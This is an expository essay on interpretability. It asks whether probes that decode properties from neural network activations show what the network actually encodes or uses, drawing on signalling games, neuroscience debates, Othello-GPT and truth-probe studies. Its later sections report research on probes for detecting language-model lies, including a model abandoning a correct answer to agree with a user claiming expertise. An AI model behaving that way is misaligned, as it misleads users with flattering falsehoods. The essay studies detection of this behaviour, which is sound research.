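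Lewis applied this to signals with the story of Paul Revere, who in 1775 waited for a sign from a Boston church tower to learn whether British troops were coming by land or by sea. In a simplified version, the sexton sees the troops and hangs one or two lanterns. Revere sees only the lanterns and prepares for one route or the other. Both men want the preparation to match the route, and neither cares how many lanterns are hung.

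Each man has four possible plans. If the two routes are equally likely, these are the proportions of nights on which Revere prepares for the right one:

| Sexton's plan | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
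| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the sixteen combinations work perfectly, and neither is better than the other, since nothing about a single lantern suits it to a land attack. Lewis called these two combinations signalling systems. Once the men have settled on one of them, neither can gain by changing his plan alone, because the score would drop to ½ or 0. They could also get stuck with the sexton always hanging one lantern and Revere always preparing for land. Revere would then learn nothing from the lanterns, but neither man could raise the score on his own.

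Mann notes that Shannon's model and Lewis's games are formally equivalent. The source can be any set of outcomes, and the receiver can respond with an action instead of a string of symbols.

### Conventions that nobody agreed on

The real Revere had arranged his signal in advance. Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, studied whether signalling systems could arise without such an arrangement, and one mechanism he examined was simple reinforcement. Suppose the sexton keeps two urns, one for each route, and each contains a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". Revere also keeps two urns, one for each signal, and each contains a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea". Every night the sexton draws a ball from the urn for the route the troops are taking and hangs the number of lanterns marked on it. Revere draws a ball from the urn for the signal he sees and prepares for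 the route marked on it. Both men then put their balls back. If Revere prepared for the right route, each man also adds another ball of the kind he drew to the same urn.

On the first night, the troops come by land, the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere happens to prepare for land. Revere's urn for one lantern now contains two "land" balls and one "sea" ball. If the troops come by sea on the second night, one lantern will lead him to prepare for sea with probability ⅓, and two lanterns with probability ½. The sexton is therefore more likely to be rewarded for hanging two lanterns when the troops come by sea, and a code begins to form from the first night's chance success. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states this process ends in one of the two signalling systems with probability one, and that chance determines which.

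Evolution can have the same effect. Skyrms explains that in the simplest games, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system if strategies spread through a population according to their success. More complicated games are less predictable. Huttegger (2007) found that populations under selection can end up with perfect communication, partial communication or none. One difficulty is that there may be little to gain from learning a code. If the troops in Revere's case came by land on nine nights out of ten, he could be right 90% of the time by ignoring the tower.

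People behave much as these models predict. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had small groups play signalling games without any explicit agreement, and the groups quickly developed signals with conventional meanings. They were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states were more common than others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for signalling systems to emerge reliably, the interactions must be repeated and the interests of sender and receiver must be broadly aligned.

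### What a convention supplies

Suppose that one lantern hangs in the tower and the troops are coming by sea. The sexton has made a mistake if one lantern means land, but not if it means sea. The signal can be wrong because the convention fixes its meaning independently of what happens on any particular night. The convention also lets us identify what went wrong. The sexton may have hung the wrong number of lanterns, fog may have hidden the second one, or Revere may have forgotten the code.

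An explicit convention is also useful because people can consult it. A telegraph operator who is unsure about dot-dash-dot can look it up, and a programmer can read the specification for PNG images. A convention that grew out of reinforcement has no such document. An observer could reconstruct it by counting the balls in the urns, but the result would be clear only after thousands of nights. Early on, when the sexton's urn for land contains two balls of one kind and one of the other, it is hard to say whether drawing the rarer ball is a mistake or part of a process that has not yet produced a code.

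### The argument applied to probes

The case against treating a successful probe as a decoder of the network's own code combines points that several authors make separately. Mann supplies the account of what makes something a code. The neuroscientist Romain Brette supplies the objection that an experimenter's way of reading a system need not be the system's own, and others have raised a similar worry about probes. Together, they suggest this argument:

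1. To decode a signal is to apply the mapping by which the sender encoded it.
2. A probe receives no such mapping. Training constructs one from activations and from labels that the experimenter supplies.
3. A mapping can predict the labels, even for new inputs, although no part of the network follows it.
4. A successful probe therefore does not show that the network encodes the property.

The first premise is too strong if it means that a decoder must have the codebook, because codebreakers manage without one. They often begin with a "crib", a piece of text they know or guess to be in the message, and work out the rest of the code from there, much as a probe begins with labelled examples. But codebreakers can be right or wrong about the code because the senders are using one. The premise should therefore require only that a mapping exists for the decoder to match. The dispute is about whether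 a neural network has such a mapping, as military radio traffic undoubtedly does.

The second premise simply describes how researchers train probes, including the ones Lasri and colleagues used to look for grammatical number in BERT.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the church tower example shows why it is plausible. The sexton hangs one lantern if the troops come by land and two if they come by sea. A bystander who writes down the number of lanterns every night for a year, and finds out each morning which way the troops came, soon learns to predict the route with 100% accuracy. The lanterns carry one bit of information about the route. Both facts hold whether Revere follows the same mapping, follows the opposite one and is wrong every night, or never looks at the tower. She therefore learns how the sexton behaves but nothing about how Revere does.

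The sexton in that story intends to signal, but a predictor can succeed without any such intention. Mann uses a distinction from the study of animal behaviour between signals, which exist because they inform a receiver, and cues, which happen to be informative. The waggle dance of honeybees is a signal because it evolved to tell other bees where food is. The sun's position is a cue, since bees navigate by it but the sun doesn't follow a code. Mutual information measures the strength of a correlation, so it cannot distinguish signals from cues.

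Some theorems of information theory apply to cues as well as signals. Mann cites a 1956 theorem by Kelly that the mutual information between a cue and the relevant state of the world limits how much a receiver can gain by using the cue, however the correlation arose. A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between an activation and a property, so a good probe score shows that the activation would be useful as a cue to someone who wanted to know the property. By Mann's standard, a good score isn't enough to show that the activation is a signal.

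Not everyone accepts that standard. Mann acknowledges that Skyrms and Isaac define content by correlation, and on that definition cues can have content too. Anyone who agrees with them, or who explains content by the purpose a state serves, can reject the step from "no shared code" to "no content". The argument also does not show whether the network relies on the mapping the probe found.

### A mind-reader who knows German

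In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, the software engineer Goedecke raises the worry about probes. He cannot read German well enough to recognise verbs, but a mind-reader who knew German could find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees one, by combining his brain's responses to the letter combinations in verbs. The mind-reader could detect this pattern reliably, yet Goedecke still wouldn't know what a German verb looks like. He compares this to claiming that an endless row of zeros encodes the prime numbers because a reader can pick out the right positions, when the information is in the encoding scheme and not in the row.

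The row of zeros is a more extreme case than any successful probe, because a sequence that never varies has no entropy and so carries no information. If a network produced the same activation for every input, a probe could only guess the most common label. In the German example, however, the information is present. Goedecke's brain registers the letters, which largely determine which words are verbs, and the mind-reader uses knowledge of German to identify the verbs. Similarly, the two-layer probe may compute an exclusive-or from two numbers that the network never compared.

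Goedecke concludes that the more sophisticated a probe is, the less we should trust it. He imagines using a model the size of GPT-4 to probe a toy language model that cannot work out what Bob thinks Anna knows. The large model would probably still find a reliable pattern for such second-order beliefs, because it could recognise them from the material the toy model was processing. He doesn't think this is a reason to give up on probes, and notes that researchers know about the problem and deliberately limit them. Control tasks and description length serve a similar purpose, and a probe's description length would include all the German it had to learn.

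But a simple probe hasn't necessarily found a mapping the network uses. The linear probe for the invented two-number network was about as simple as a probe can be, and the next layer still might not have used the difference the probe relied on. Goedecke's other test, strengthening or weakening the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, is more relevant here. He recommends not trusting any pattern, however satisfying, until it has passed that test.

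### Brette's case against neural codes

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute over the brain. They commonly say that neurons "encode" features of the world in spikes, the brief electrical pulses they use to communicate. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argued that this way of speaking is often misleading, and the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 commentaries.

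One of his objections is that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the spikes don't carry. Suppose a neuron's spike count tracks the angle of a bar on a screen while everything else stays the same. If the experimenter also varies the contrast, the same count may occur at several different angles, so a reader who has only the count can't tell which angle the experimenter showed, though she knows. The same difficulty arises in language models, where the directions that Karlekar and colleagues found for grammatical number often failed when the sentence structure changed.

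Brette also objects that neural codes are informative only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. The experimenter can compare spikes with the stimulus, but the animal has no separate access to the stimulus. His reply to the commentaries, *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019), gives the example of adaptation. Many sensory neurons fire less and less while a stimulus stays constant, and some researchers interpret this as a way of transmitting more information. Brette answers that changing a code helps only a reader who knows how it has changed. The experimenter knows this, but anyone who says that the brain decodes the spikes has to explain how the rest of the brain tracks the change.

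In the reply, Brette also uses "decode" more strictly, to mean turning signals back into the kind of thing the original message was. Experimenters do this literally when they convert spikes into an angle in degrees. The brain turns spikes into more spikes and movements, so Brette thinks "decoding" describes it only metaphorically. Mirski and Bickhard, two commentators he quotes, argue that an encoding always requires an interpreter who already knows what is encoded and how. If the brain's knowledge of the world consisted of encodings, the brain would need an inner interpreter, whose own knowledge would also need explaining.

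Merker, another commentator, complained that neuroscientists use "code" for any relation they observe. He held that the assignments in a proper code are arbitrary, meaning that different ones would have worked as well. His example is the genetic code, in which groups of three nucleotides correspond to amino acids. This mapping is arbitrary even though nobody agreed on it. A correlation alone isn't enough to make something a code. The firing of heart cells varies with running speed, but few people would say that the heart encodes running speed.

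Brette gives an example from hearing. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by the difference in loudness between their two ears. In a part of the brainstem called the lateral superior olive, researchers found neurons whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with this difference, and for decades most researchers accepted that these neurons encoded it. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that earlier researchers had recorded from interneurons by mistake. They had missed the principal neurons, which send the region's output to other areas and fire only briefly in response to such sounds. A decoder trained on the old recordings could have been very accurate even though the recorded cells don't carry the region's output.

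Brette's remaining objection is that talk of coding suggests a causal chain from stimulus to encoder to decoder to behaviour, while in the brain everything affects everything else and the animal's actions change what it perceives. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, replied that parts of a system can have functions of their own, as the heart does in circulating blood, and that encoding and decoding can be such functions. They added that simple causal chains often approximate systems with feedback well. Brette answered that studying the parts in pairs can miss how the whole works. For example, three gears that each mesh with the other two cannot turn, although any two of them would turn without the third.

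This objection applies much less to the networks that researchers probe. In BERT, no later layer affects an earlier one while the network processes a sentence, so the causal chain that Brette considers a fiction in the brain is a fair description of the network. His points about the experimenter's privileged position still apply, because the network's later layers never receive the labels that a probe learns from. Santoro and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, doubted the metaphor's value for a more practical reason. They called it an insufficient guide to building AI and thought that studying learning, control and optimisation had yielded more insight than studying codes.

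Brette has kept to his position, and his book on the concepts of neuroscience, *The brain, in theory* (2026), has a chapter on neural codes. In *Modest and immodest neural codes* (2019), the commentary that concedes the most to both sides, Cao and Rathkopf accept that his arguments work against the "immodest" codes that neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study. They don't think the arguments work against "modest" codes, which neurons may learn for themselves, but they expect such codes to explain only a modest amount.

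## The experimenter's labels as a code

Before training a probe, an experimenter decides what to look for. In the BERT experiments, she labels nouns as singular or plural. These labels are a code that maps inputs to categories. The network never receives this code and may categorise the same inputs differently. A probe can fail even though the network has organised the information well, because the labels don't match the network's categories. A probe can also succeed by detecting something else that correlates with the labels. Experiments on the board game Othello provide the clearest example of the first problem. Research on whether language models distinguish true sentences from false ones has found many examples of the second.

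### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Each move was a token, such as C5, for one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The lists contained nothing about boards, colours or rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained without any games that open with C5, made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

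Li and colleagues tested whether the activations encoded the state of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4% on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained copy. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the trained network, compared with 25.4% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

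They also tested whether the network's predictions depended on this information. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one chosen square differently, for instance as black instead of white, and let the network continue. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

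### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. For odd-numbered moves, which Black makes, they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours". For even-numbered moves they did the reverse. These were the accuracies at the best layer:

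| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The first two moves of a game on a four-by-four board show how the two sets of labels are related. White starts with discs on b2 and c3, and Black with discs on c2 and b3. Black plays a2, trapping the white disc on b2 between a2 and c2 and turning it black. White answers with a1, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between a1 and c3 and turns it white again.

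| Square | After move 1 (Black's) | After move 2 (White's) |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | empty | white, mine |
| a2 | black, mine | black, yours |
| b2 | black, mine | white, mine |
| c2 | black, mine | black, yours |
| b3 | black, mine | black, yours |
| c3 | white, yours | white, mine |

The disc on b2 changes colour but remains "mine". The four discs that keep their colour all change from "mine" to "yours" or the other way round. Nobody can translate between the two labellings without knowing the parity of the move, that is, whether its number is odd or even. If we write +1 for "mine", for an odd move and for black, and −1 for "yours", for an even move and for white, the rule is

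colour = owner × parity

This is the exclusive-or function in another notation, so a linear probe cannot decode colour even if the activation contains both owner and parity as clean directions. It can still find the empty squares. On average, 46% of the squares are empty over a 60-move game, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 73% of the time, close to the linear probe's 75%. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product of owner and parity.

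Anyone who knows whether the move number is odd or even can convert black/white labels into "mine"/"yours" labels and back, so measuring mutual information would not have shown which labelling the network used. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy did not show this either. Li and colleagues' interventions could not settle the question, because after any given move, changing a square from black to white is the same as changing it either from "mine" to "yours" or from "yours" to "mine", depending on whose turn it is.

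Nanda and colleagues made more informative interventions, in which they added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The direction for "mine" stands for black after an odd move and white after an even one, so if the network had stored colours, adding it would have pushed half the squares towards the wrong colour. Flipping discs this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the nonlinear method, and removing a disc with the "empty" direction left 0.02. They also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier positions, attended only to every other move, and so to the moves of one player.

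In hindsight, the relative labels suit the game, since the rules are the same for both colours. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", and they don't claim to have found the network's only categories. A linear probe could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the full board, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues also imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher might call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance.

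In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid using board labels. They trained seven language models on Othello games and looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%, where 100% would mean that the activations pointed in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier probing results. But the alignment does not show what the shared structure represents. The two models with the highest similarity had trained on only 20,000 games, and each still proposed illegal moves about a third of the time.

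### What a truth label might track

An exact rule connects Othello's two labellings. Researchers who probe for truth have no such rule. They label sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" true or false. The labels record what people judge to be true, which usually coincides with several other things. True sentences tend to be sentences that people often write. They also tend to agree with what the model holds, in the modest sense of what it would consistently answer if asked. (Whether a model has beliefs in a fuller sense is a separate question.)

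For the sentence about Paris, the facts, what people often say, the model's answer and the annotator's label all agree, but for other sentences they can differ. People often say that bats are blind, which is false, and a model may consistently answer that it is false. If an annotator marks "Bats are blind" as true, the label disagrees with both the facts and the model's answer. Hardly anyone may have written down where a small village is, and the model may get its location wrong. A probe trained only on sentences like the one about Paris could be tracking any of these things, and you can't tell which from its accuracy on similar sentences.

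In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained nonlinear classifiers to detect truth in a model's activations. In an early test, Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). One possible cause is that a probe detects something other than truth, such as whether a city and a country belong together. That probe would be right about "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", but wrong about "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Australia".

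Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that such failures depended more on the language model than on the probe, so they tested models of increasing ability. According to Poulis and colleagues, the 2025 study found that probes generalised well across simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

Poulis and colleagues found that the layer matters too. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B using affirmative statements about cities. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, as would a probe that detected whether the two things named belong together. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds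 of statement. Testing only affirmative statements would have given a researcher no reason to prefer the middle layers over layers 4 to 10.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

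The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each. It then standardises the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, which removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. Finally it trains a linear probe that assigns the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

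(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the evasive solution of giving both texts a probability of one half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The training uses no labels, although researchers still need some other information to decide which end of the resulting direction means "true".

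Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any feature that divides questions into two groups, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for those questions and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe could compute such a feature, or that training would find it.

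Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that training does find features other than truth. In one, they asked the language model Chinchilla to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out, though, that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

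A linear probe trained with labels still worked in these experiments, so the activations still carried the review's sentiment. The label-free methods had picked whatever distinction was most prominent. CCS also agreed closely with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency cannot be enough to identify truth. More logical requirements may not help much, because a model that can imitate many people may well have features for what each of them would consider true, and those features would be consistent too. Supervised probes have a different problem, because nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

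### How truth probes generalise

Later research has mostly returned to labels and tested how well a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that probes transferred between tests of factual recall, but that for most pairs of tasks the probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. It concluded that models have no universal direction for truth.

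Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that the angle between two probes' directions is a poor guide to whether the probes classify alike. In their data from Llama 3.3 70B, the activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably in fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still classify everything the same way. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variance in how well they transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle.

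Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. They scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model had given up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the experimenters counted true statements as lies. A probe that detects truth should score below chance on the second test, which shows how much the score depends on what the experimenters label honest.

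A single probe trained on all these datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that general and specific directions for truth coexist, and that narrow training data often fail to reveal the general one. But they suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones. Adding the general direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions slightly increased it.

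A probe may also fail when the task gets harder. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about how many of the cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

The most direct evidence that truth probes detect correlates of truth comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs. For example, a model told to be a conspiracy theorist said that the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with scores between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But they could have done so by detecting the character descriptions, which preceded every false answer and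 no true answer. The researchers therefore placed the true and the false answers after the same description.

They also built three tests in which a correlate of truth pointed the wrong way. In the first, earlier examples made the false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the false answer matched a character's private belief. In the third, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction: to "What is 7 + 6?", with an answer required in square brackets, the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". These are the scores of three earlier probes and a new one:

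| Training data | Same character description | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes evidently relied on whether an answer followed instructions, which correlated with truth in their training data. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model had instructions to answer incorrectly. The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from those correlates. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive. But there are probably other correlates. On a newer model,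 Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character description.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels instead. They took a model's own answers to trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" to each, and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Every answer appeared equally often under both labels, so the probe could not predict the label from the answer's length or style alone. Probes trained this way on one dataset beat conventional ones in five of six tests on new datasets, with scores between 0.57 and 0.74. On the original dataset, the conventional probes did better in two of the three models, as expected if they relied on shortcuts specific to that dataset. But the conventional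 probes read a different token, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

Like Othello's colours, each new label is an exclusive-or of two facts, here whether the answer is correct and which word follows it. Nonlinear probes beat linear ones in most of the tests, and Bhandari and colleagues infer that a single direction misses part of the model's information about correctness. But a nonlinear probe could also have combined the two facts itself.

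None of these experiments cleanly separates what is true from what the model treats as true. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by the answer that the ordinary assistant would consistently give, but they discarded every question on which that answer was wrong, so the facts and the model's usual answers coincide in the remaining questions. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used both kinds of label for a related property, whether a statement is coherent. The model, Gemma 3 4B, classified 12 of 85 statements as coherent and Lee classified 17, and they often disagreed about which ones. Linear probes predicted Lee's labels with a balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, of up to 0.79, and the model's own with up to 0.92, though the second figure is uncertain because one class had only 12 statements.

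## Use: whether the network reads what the probe reads

Even a truth probe that worked on every kind of sentence would show only that a researcher can tell true sentences from false ones using the activations. The network itself might not use this difference. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans, and some inferred too much from successful decoding.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named this inference the decoder's dictum. It holds that if experimenters can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false. They use a modest notion of representation, on which an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays its role in the system because of that information.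 The dictum therefore fails if the brain doesn't use the information that experimenters decode.

The best case for the dictum relies on a resemblance between linear classifiers and neurons, which both (roughly, in the case of neurons) add up their inputs with different weights. Applied to an artificial network, the argument goes like this:

1. A linear probe recovers a property from a layer's activations.
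2. The units in the next layer also take weighted sums of those activations.
3. A unit in the next layer could therefore recover the property in the same way.
4. The network therefore does recover it, and the activations represent it.

The second premise is only approximately true of brains, but artificial networks are built that way. The third step is also sound, since a unit with the probe's weights would compute the probe's score. The fourth step doesn't follow, because there are infinitely many weighted sums of 768 numbers and the next layer need not compute the probe's. Training sets the next layer's weights to improve the network's performance on its task and the probe's weights to predict the experimenter's labels, and nothing in either procedure makes the two agree. It also isn't enough for some later unit to respond to the probe's direction. Each of BERT's layers contains 3,072 units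 that take the same 768 numbers as input, so a change in almost any direction will affect some of them slightly. The network uses the probe's direction only if that effect changes what the network goes on to do.

Ritchie and colleagues support this with evidence from vision research. Most cells in the brain area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet classifiers trained on brain scans identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The likely reason is a bias in V1's responses to different directions, which has little to do with how either area encodes motion. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any combination of measurements that distinguishes the conditions. Neuroscientists already distrusted nonlinear classifiers for this reason but considered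 linear ones safe.

Part of the difficulty in decoding brain activity comes from the scanner, which averages over many thousands of cells at each point. Probes of artificial networks don't have this problem because they read the exact activations. But like brain decoders, they can use any information that helps them classify, whether or not the network uses it.

To show that working scientists believe the dictum, Ritchie and colleagues cite six papers, published between 2005 and 2014, that state or strongly imply it. The motion results count against the dictum even if it is limited to whichever area allows the best decoding. Poor decoding is also an unreliable guide to what an area represents. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain areas in the macaque brain, although recordings from single cells show that those areas represent it strongly.

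A more promising reply is to require that decoding also predict behaviour. Williams and colleagues decoded the category of a shape from two parts of the visual system while people performed a task. In the lateral occipital cortex, decoding worked only on trials that people got right. In retinotopic cortex, it worked equally well on trials they got right and trials they got wrong. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence of use, but they don't think it is enough, because information that the brain doesn't use can correlate with information that it does. They recommend testing whether the structure of the activity fits a psychological model, such as one that predicts how quickly people respond. Researchers who study artificial networks can test use more directly by changing the activations and seeing what happens.

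### Defining and testing use

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define use in terms of such changes. A classifier uses a property M if there are two values of it, m₁ and m₂, for which

P(output | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(output | do(M = m₂))

The expression do(M = m₁) means that an experimenter sets M to m₁, instead of selecting inputs where M already has that value. Su and Zhang use a small example to prove that a property can be decodable but unused. The activation is a pair of independent numbers (M, Z), and the output is the sign of Z. A probe on the first number recovers M perfectly, but changing M never affects the output.

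To test whether BERT uses what a probe found at the sixth layer, an experimenter has to change the activation at that layer and leave the sentence alone. If she instead replaces "boy" with "boys" in the sentence, BERT will probably choose a different verb, but this doesn't show that it relied on what the probe found. There are three common ways to change the activation.

**Removal** takes the property out of the activations for every input. The experimenter then measures how much worse the network performs its task.

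**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction, usually the probe's, to the activation. The experimenter chooses how far to push.

**Interchange** uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The experimenter runs the network on both, replaces part of the base's activation with the matching part of the source's, and lets the network continue. If she has found the part that carries the property, the output should now be the one that suits the source. To swap a single direction v of length 1, she changes the base's activation h by

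Δh = (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The table shows the results of these tests on Su and Zhang's network. The base is (1, 2), which gives a positive output, and the source is (−1, −3), which gives a negative one.

| Test | First number changed | Output | Second number changed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (set to 0) | (0, 2) | positive | (1, 0) | undecided |
| Steering by −1 | (0, 2) | positive | (1, 1) | positive |
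| Steering by −4 | (−3, 2) | positive | (1, −2) | negative |
| Interchange | (−1, 2) | positive | (1, −3) | negative |

Changing the first number never affects the output. The second number controls the output, but steering it by −1 doesn't reveal this because the push is too small. Interchange avoids this problem by replacing the number with its value from a real input.

Almost any large disturbance will change the network's output, so a change isn't always informative. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) therefore use a stricter standard, which they call intervention faithfulness. If an experimenter changes a person's birth year from 1925 to 1985 in the activations, the network should give the answer that would be correct for someone born in 1985.

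### Properties that the task doesn't require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, gave early evidence that networks encode more than they need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the first network, they selected about 70,000 sentence pairs, from a collection of about 393,000, in which every main verb was in the past tense, so distinguishing past from present could not help the network judge them. They trained a second network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both networks for tense on new sentences.

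The probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy for the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% for the other network, while guessing would get 50%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and the object. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both networks.

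In a simpler task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which didn't affect the correct answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with lower-dimensional activations. Training may not remove irrelevant information when a network has spare capacity.

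These experiments show that a network can encode a property without needing it, but they don't quite show that the network ignores the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences has had no chance to learn to treat present-tense ones the same way, so its judgements might still change with the tense, and only an intervention could rule that out.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe and then deleted from every activation the part that lay along the probe's direction w:

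h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In the invented two-number network, deleting the direction (1, −1) gives "keys" (5, 4) and "key" (4, 5) the same activation, (4.5, 4.5). A real network usually has other directions that carry the same property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label.

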